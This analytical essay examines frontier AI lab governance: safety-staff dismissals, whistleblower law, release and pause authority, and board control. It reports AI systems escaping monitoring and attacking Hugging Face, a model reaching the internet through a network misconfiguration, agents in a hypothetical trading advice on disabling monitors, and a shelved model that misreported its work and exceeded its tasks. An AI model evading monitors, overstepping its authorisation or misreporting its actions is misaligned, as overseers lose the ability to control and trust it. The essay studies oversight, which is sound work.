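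The timing suggests that advocacy played some part. All three had recently criticised the industry or OpenAI in public, and their work touched the company's most sensitive subjects. But people who work closely with outside safety groups are also the most likely to break a rule about outside contact, so employees who speak out would be more likely than others to have committed a real breach. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with METR's staff. If many did and only the outspoken ones lost their jobs, the explanation that OpenAI was enforcing a neutral policy would look weak.

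In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will judge for themselves whether it was.

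OpenAI may be silent partly because of its experience in 2024. thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done, and that the explanation made the company look worse. Lawyers also commonly advise employers to say little about a dismissal, so OpenAI would probably be vague whether its case was strong or weak.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three described the earlier culture as open and said the company had encouraged them to disagree and to consult independent experts. But two years earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish. Both accounts come from people who left on bad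 terms or in protest, and nobody has surveyed the staff who stayed.

OpenAI continued to work with outside evaluators after the dismissals. Later in October the company said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. Embedded evaluators still depend on employees to point out what to look at, and Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

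### Leaving and founding a rival

Some of the most consequential departures from an AI company led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela and several senior colleagues also left, and they launched the company in 2021. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

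By leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders gained every power they had lacked there, including the power to decide which research got compute. They also made it easier for later dissenters to leave, because a safety researcher unhappy at OpenAI could now move to a rival with similar models, as Leike did in May 2024. But they added another frontier developer, with investors to satisfy and products to ship, to a race that many of them considered dangerous. Whether their departure reduced the overall risk depends on how much Anthropic's example and research restrained other companies and how much its competition sped them up, and no one has measured either effect.

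Few people can repeat this, since training a frontier model now costs far more than it did in 2021. Most people who resign can only hope to be heard. Leike's criticism on leaving was widely reported, but OpenAI still dissolved his team. In the same month, another colleague, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions between its teams, according to Fortune (2024).

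Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seems to have had more effect. He had read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a shock. Days later he resigned and warned publicly that some researchers saw a real risk that the AI they were building would kill everyone, Hindustan Times reported. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his equity vested. Giving up that money made his sincerity easier to believe.

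After Coxon's warning spread, Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research, meaning slowing it so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, METR's findings had alarmed many others, and staff had been circulating a letter about pacing all summer, so Coxon's resignation may have affected when the chief executives spoke more than what they came to believe. By resigning, he also gave up his access to Anthropic's models and meetings, so he can't repeat the warning later with fresh inside knowledge.

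### Letters and political money

In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave together, which helped bring Altman back. Later staff letters have had fewer signatures or did not include such a threat. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblower law was of little use because it mostly protects people who report crimes, while the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

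In 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates and law professors asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's restructuring, NBC DFW reported. Both officials had legal power over the decision.

The much larger "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 2026 asked the US government to pace AI development. Wang wrote that she was one of 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff of the frontier labs. Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. It also assumes that nearly all the signatories worked at those labs when she counted, which would mean they were asking the government to slow down their own employers.

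Those employers had little to fear directly from the petition, though. Its signatories worked at competing companies and did not threaten to resign, and a lab could lose 8% of its staff and keep operating. They also asked for something that no single employer could grant. The comparison with 2023 is therefore a bit unfair, since Altman's supporters wanted one decision from four directors and could make the company worthless if they didn't get it. The petition could still influence politicians, and it showed worried employees how many others agreed with them.

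In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI employees saw political donations by Brockman and his wife, Anna, as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. The couple had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group backs candidates who favour AI, and had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman said the gift was personal.

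At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's connection to Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, Kwon gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject, Lovely reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

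Staff had also warned that the donation damaged the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarises Lovely's reporting. A rival with a more cautious image therefore gave employees leverage even if none of them resigned. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000, about 1% of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future, for an opposing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

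The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision, but it had an interest in claiming a victory. The timing allows other explanations. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the second gift would arrive by the end of March, but it did not (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). Brockman was already late before the meeting with Lehane, perhaps because staff had complained earlier or for reasons of his own. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending.

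The group's methods had also become embarrassing. Reporters had linked its operation to a campaign that paid influencers to post anti-China messages, and Lehane told journalists that he disliked some of its tactics. OpenAI was also moving towards support for state safety laws that the super PAC had spent money opposing. It had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after employees objected, OpenAI stopped supporting it and endorsed a much stricter bill. The group could manage without him because the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

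Brockman's message is fairly good evidence that the protest mattered, because he said its effect on staff troubled him. It does not show that he would have paid without the protest. The personal gift was also easy to give up, since withholding it saved Brockman money and cost OpenAI nothing, whereas giving up a model design might lose the company customers.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI companies. The rules protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Alignment researchers and security engineers would often qualify, but contractors, or a salesperson who happened to see an alarming message, probably would not.

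The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's own rules, such as its reporting duties, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing something the law lists, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

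This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter, because an employee can report a danger that breaks no law. But the threshold is high. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes in a store of software packages, and few people who saw this could have explained how it might lead to 50 deaths. A report is most useful in these early weeks, when warnings tend to look minor.

SB 53 also limits who may receive the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to whoever uses it and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

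The burden of proof favours employees once they get to court. A worker must show that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps workers in cases with mixed motives, like the one OpenAI's critics allege, but only if they made a protected report.

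European law protects more people. From August 2026, under its original timetable, the AI Act applies the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help them report. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had another reason.

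The directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one could itself be a breach. Geography is probably a larger problem, because member states apply the directive through their own laws and courts. An engineer at an office in Paris or Dublin could use it much more easily than one in San Francisco.

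The US Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It would give whistleblowers six years to bring a claim but no financial reward.

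The bill will lapse and must be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the new session opens in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. Support for the idea from members of both parties improves its chances.

Congress could also weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one sponsor of an earlier federal package as saying that it would have replaced state frontier safety laws with national rules. By November the same sponsor was reworking the safety bill to override only state laws that were less strict. SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive either version, depending on how the drafters define the state laws to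 be replaced.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, through the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force, through national laws | Pending on 5 November 2026 |
| People it covers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers of most kinds, including former staff and contractors | Current and former employees, and contractors |
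| Subject of the report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A security weakness, a violation or a neglected danger |
| Who may receive it | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | Federal officials, Congress and people in the company who can act |

### An employee who tells an outside evaluator

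Suppose Maya tests models for hacking skills at a large developer in San Francisco. She sees agents in a training run exchanging advice on how to switch off their monitors, and has good reason to think the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage if it escaped. She tells her manager, who decides to continue. She then describes what she saw to an evaluator from an outside group the company hired, and the company fires her for it.

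Maya is almost certainly a covered employee, and her belief probably meets the test. SB 53 protects her report to her manager but not her conversation with the evaluator, because an outside evaluator, even one with a desk, a badge and a login, is not a public authority, a person with authority over her or another covered employee.

Maya could still sue, arguing that her report to her manager contributed to her dismissal. The company would answer that it would have fired anyone who gave confidential information to an outsider without permission. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a written policy consistently applied to other staff would help considerably. Maya might also argue under California's general law that her dismissal violated public policy, but the question is unsettled and she would be risking her career to test it.

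SB 53 would have protected her if she had sent the same description to the attorney general. It would probably also have protected her if she had sent it to a federal office that tests AI models, since such an office is a federal authority. She therefore had the least protection in talking to a private evaluator, who may be the person best able to tell whether she is right.

An employer can fill part of this gap with an instruction like Anthropic's, to share information with METR except on subjects such as model architectures. An employee with such an instruction could show that she had permission, but she would have to judge for herself which details about a dangerous behaviour would reveal a secret architecture. The company can also withdraw the permission.

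Korbak's case is close to Maya's, except that talking to METR was part of his job. His conversations with METR also fall outside SB 53's list of recipients. Balesni has a slightly better argument for protection, because he discussed his proposal with a director and a senior executive. A court would have to decide whether they had authority over him and whether a proposal about future designs disclosed a specific and substantial danger. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a safe way to report concerns to an independent expert organisation, but neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill provides one.

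## Who decides whether a model is trained, used or released

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade someone with the authority to stop it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a person or committee in the company's leadership has that authority. The companies' safety frameworks require leaders to collect evidence and hear advice before they decide, but rarely let the advisers make the decision.

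### From test result to launch at OpenAI

When OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model, evaluators first run automated tests under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The tests measure the model's skill in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may be dangerous. The evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

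The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The two thresholds are "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model with High capability could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model with Critical capability could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole process itself if connected to laboratory equipment.

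If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. The advisory group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

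The advisory group cannot hold up a launch. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and may decide without it. The framework explicitly rules out a "filibuster" and calls for the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group does approve the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, and it has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. That final say could matter a good deal, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

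Even a clear test result doesn't settle whether OpenAI may release a model. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but attaches no probability to that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praises the 2025 version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the framework barely indicates how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment". An evaluator who opposes a launch therefore has to argue that the safeguards are insufficient, and the person arguing against her also decides whether they are.

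Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, except for very sensitive material. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the framework.

### Training and internal deployment

OpenAI wrote most of these rules for releases, and they apply less clearly to models that stay inside the company. If an agent substantially advances the frontier, the framework covers it even when only employees use it. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. The rules mostly don't affect training until a model reaches the Critical threshold, when safeguards are also required during development.

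OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, lets the company approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify who gives that approval. For details, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*'s appendix on decisions, which is mainly about deployment.

The two documents also define disaster differently. The legal one uses SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So a risk could be large enough to concern a regulator but too small for the framework OpenAI uses for its most serious decisions.

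OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more even process, in which a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. But the company writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The new process involves many more decisions than the old one, so the group probably can't examine them all. OpenAI has not published a rule for which decisions the group must see.

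### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes the main elements of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as capability thresholds, risk reports, approval by executives and, in some cases, outside review. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy, made the final decision together. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. They didn't need either body's consent, but the directors would have heard about a contested release in time to object.

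Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching a critical capability level. Staff then prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. A company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Councils handle this sort of review, so outsiders can't easily tell which executive would be accountable for a bad decision.

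The table combines these texts with ordinary company authority where they are silent.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | Evaluators, with outside testers if the company thinks it necessary | Evaluators, with outside review in some cases | Evaluators and the staff who write the safety case |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, and sometimes outside ones | Safety and responsibility staff |
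| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Who can reverse it | The board | The board | Google's and Alphabet's leaders |
| Training | Leaders; safeguards required at the Critical threshold | Leaders; no firm pledge to pause since February 2026 | Leaders; the framework sets security levels for model weights |
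| Internal deployment | A safety review, since 2026 | Executives, using risk reports | A safety case for large-scale use of models that can automate AI research |
| Who changes the framework | Leaders, after the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust (2025 text) | Management |

The last row may matter most. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change to the *Preparedness Framework* the same way he approves a release, although the board could reverse him. Under Anthropic's 2025 text, executives needed the board's agreement to loosen their own rules.

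The advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs, the general counsel and other executives can all propose changes to OpenAI's legal framework. Its lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and the company has to publish them with its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders get a record of each change only after it has taken effect. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team in July, the head of preparedness may have lost much of their staff two months after OpenAI published the framework.

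### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The argument is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere. The company must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

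These conditions would prevent some kinds of race. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But a third company with no such rule could release a model with almost no safeguards, and the first two could then weaken theirs towards that level. The announcement is probably the most useful condition, since outsiders could at least dispute OpenAI's claim about its rival.

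Under the framework, the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce this, so a rival's conduct could affect a release decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the February 2026 version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

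Anthropic might have been unable to keep its old pledge, and a company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure has some reason to drop it openly beforehand. But a firm pledge gives a worried researcher something to cite. Under the new version, she has to show both that safeguards are inadequate and that Anthropic is far enough ahead to stop, and executives know much more than she does about how far ahead it is. Competitors are also most likely to be close behind when the race is fastest, which is probably when she would most want a pause.

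In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. So a company can pause without a rule that requires it. But without such a rule, its leaders choose when to start again, and nobody else can object that they haven't met a required condition.

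OpenAI has cited competition as a reason for rules that bind every developer. In December 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed common standards that would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed limit. They said OpenAI had chosen to pause despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Their proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits.

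### The revision after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack because the harm came from training and testing, before anyone had proposed a release. The company's monitoring had focused on internal deployment and frontier training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped.

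OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the company's reasons for rewriting the rules. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded that the existing framework was too narrow, and wanted one that combined monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

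The change that most affects who has authority is a small one to how OpenAI handles security alerts. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before this rule, on-call staff looked at an alert and advised that the run could continue. The new rule reverses the burden of proof, so staff who are unsure should stop the run. It also gives this authority to people far below the chief executive who are on duty and looking at the evidence.

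The rule doesn't specify who may restart a run or overrule the people who paused it. An on-call engineer who stops an expensive run over a false alarm might worry about her performance review, and OpenAI has not described any protection for her. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself, which gives managers a reason to cut the monitoring when they need to save money.

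OpenAI is still writing much of the replacement. Guidelines it published on 29 September cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both kinds of deployment. They describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of any model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached it. By 18 August, it had paused a significant number of Astra workloads while letting others continue under stricter security. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September,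 confirmed the Critical designation and still linked to the 2025 framework.

Whether OpenAI complied depends on when it had specified the new standard, which it was writing during the same few weeks. OpenAI's leaders could end the halt by deciding that their own specification was good enough, without any outsider's agreement. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since the security work seems to have been substantial, but the rule left much more to management's discretion than the word "halt" suggests.

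### Two alleged bypasses

The two best-known cases of someone allegedly bypassing OpenAI's release process date from before the *Preparedness Framework*, when OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In both cases, the reviewers may not have had the chance to say no.

The first concerns a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in the test without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them afterwards. The central claim is fairly secure because Microsoft's revised account was less favourable to itself.

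Microsoft made that decision, and OpenAI's safety staff could not have stopped it by voting, because Microsoft already had the model and the servers to run it. The safety board could have been effective only if Microsoft had waited for it or OpenAI had withheld the model until the review was finished.

The second case is a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. In her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the safety board. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so. Murati has testified under oath that Altman misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review, apparently referring to the same episode. Altman has attributed his conflicts with colleagues to misunderstandings, and one is possible here, since lawyers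 often give conditional advice that people remember as a yes or a no.

If Murati is right, Altman could avoid a review by persuading the executive in charge that none was necessary, without having to overrule the reviewers. Under the current framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, which should make this harder. But someone still has to raise the question with the group. Murati found the discrepancy only because she checked, and she was senior enough to call the lawyer herself.

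### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's leaders stopped some work at least three times after the Hugging Face attack. They immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. Later they paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios noted that OpenAI had first announced some pauses after assessing Astra's cyber capabilities, so the attack was not the only cause.

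The third pause came after a model in training used a configuration error in the network's address system to reach the internet on 20 September. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

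The company has not said who made the decision in any of these cases. Altman must have approved, or at least accepted, an order covering all of OpenAI's strongest models, because he had the authority to lift it. The safety teams could recommend such a pause but had no written right to impose one. They were in a much stronger position to pause a single run. By September, staff woken by an alert were expected to pause activity they couldn't clear, and the quick response on the 20th suggests that OpenAI had people in place to do it.

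OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitors already knew what that attack looked like. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had found in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. It also tried to use outside tools when that could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra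 Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained why OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. She said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that the model had not met the bar for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks.

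Jain's explanation doesn't establish that she made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he designated. That could have been Jain, but OpenAI has not said whether it was. Her team could not have forced the result, but the framework gave the team a strong argument. A model with High or Critical capability needs a safeguards report on misalignment, and one way to make that report convincing is to show that the model follows instructions and rarely deceives. Researchers would have struggled to write a convincing report if their tests had shown the opposite.

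The shelving is only moderate evidence that safety staff can stop a product. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work would annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny that month and already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It would be stronger evidence if safety staff stopped a model that customers loved because of a danger those customers would never notice.

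### Four tests of an answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a system, rather than just recommend stopping it. To rule out general statements of support, they require four things in any answer. It must identify a person with defined authority, not just a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must show that someone has used the power to stop a system or tested it under independent observation, or the company must admit that neither has happened.

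The table applies the paper's tests to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first as written in 2025 and then with what OpenAI has disclosed since. The paper itself doesn't score any company.

| Test | The 2025 text | With later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Fails: gives the decision to the chief executive "or a person designated by them" | Fails: no named decision-maker for the pauses or the shelved release |
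| A date | Passes: 15 April 2025 | Passes |
| A number | Fails: no count of decisions, challenges or stops | Partly passes: response times and lengths of pauses, but no count of challenges |
| A stop used or tested | Fails: describes powers without any record of their use | Passes for management; no known use of the board's power to reverse a release |

By the paper's standard, an answer must meet all four tests to count. Knowing who OpenAI's chief executive is may not be enough to meet the first, because he can pass the decision to someone else and the public may never learn that he did. The advisory group's members are even harder to identify. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the framework didn't list them, though a spokesperson said Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. The framework doesn't name the person who replaced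 her after she left in 2026.

OpenAI's published numbers are useful but mostly cover technical controls. For example, its "Control Room" can cut off further output from a research model within 35 seconds of receiving a stop command. That is an improvement if it works, and an outside observer could easily time it, but it doesn't address whether anyone will give the command. A count of the advisory group's recommendations, and of how many Altman rejected, would be more informative, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing how its models work.

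Counts of stops can also mislead. A company with many stops might be vigilant, or it might be careless earlier in the process, so Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on decisions that changed after a challenge. They also suggest publishing how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, fixed in advance, for which checks must be finished before the next step. OpenAI's new reviews between stages resemble that rule, but the company controls the timing and decides when a review is complete.

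Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in companies keeping more records. Nobody has yet tried their proposals at a frontier developer.

### Would naming people make them too cautious?

A person whose name is on a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing to operate on the sickest. An executive at an AI company might delay a useful model for months because nobody gets blamed when medical research moves more slowly than it could have. She might also demand so many signatures that it is again unclear who is responsible.

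At present, executives mostly face pressure to launch. Delaying a launch loses revenue that colleagues can measure, while the harm from a premature launch may never happen, or may happen to strangers. Some personal accountability for that harm would help balance the pressure, but how much is guesswork. The paper acknowledges that its safeguards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Its main safeguard is to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. Someone who did all this but was unlucky could use the record in their defence. This seems right in principle, but people tend to write differently when they know investigators may read their documents. Every warning could receive a polite written answer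 without anyone taking it seriously, and the record could hide this from reviewers.

Scapegoating is the more serious worry at a company where the chief executive can designate someone else to decide, because he could assign a risky launch to a deputy, whose name would then be on it. To prevent that, the record would have to show who delegated the decision and with what instructions. The paper does call for the record to preserve the wider chain of evidence and challenge, and says that one person shouldn't bear the blame for a whole institution's failure.

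The advice of 27 June would be a difficult case for any such system. The on-call staff who thought the run could continue would be easy to identify and blame, but they were advising under a process other people had designed, about behaviour few people had seen before. A fair record would name whoever approved the resumption of testing in July, and whoever was responsible for making sure the approver heard what the on-call staff knew.

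## Boards, trusts and controlling owners

A chief executive who can overrule safety advisers still answers to whoever elects the board. A charity's board chooses OpenAI's directors, a trust chooses most of Anthropic's, and a parent company or a founder has the final say at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By contrast, shareholders elect the board at an ordinary listed company, usually with one vote per share.

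OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The directors may give up profit for that purpose, but the public can't make them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing these interests badly, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Most of the control therefore comes from special shares and agreements that each company has added.

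### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity. In 2024 its leaders planned a conversion that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which also describes her role. After both officials intervened, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that the charity would still control. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

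The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the restructuring with about 26% of the company. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had most of the rest. Regardless of these stakes, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors as long as it keeps its separate Class N shares. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would need the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors.

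Both states' documents give the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so others may also have a right to remove them. Investors could at most remove a director they disliked, because the foundation would still choose the replacement.

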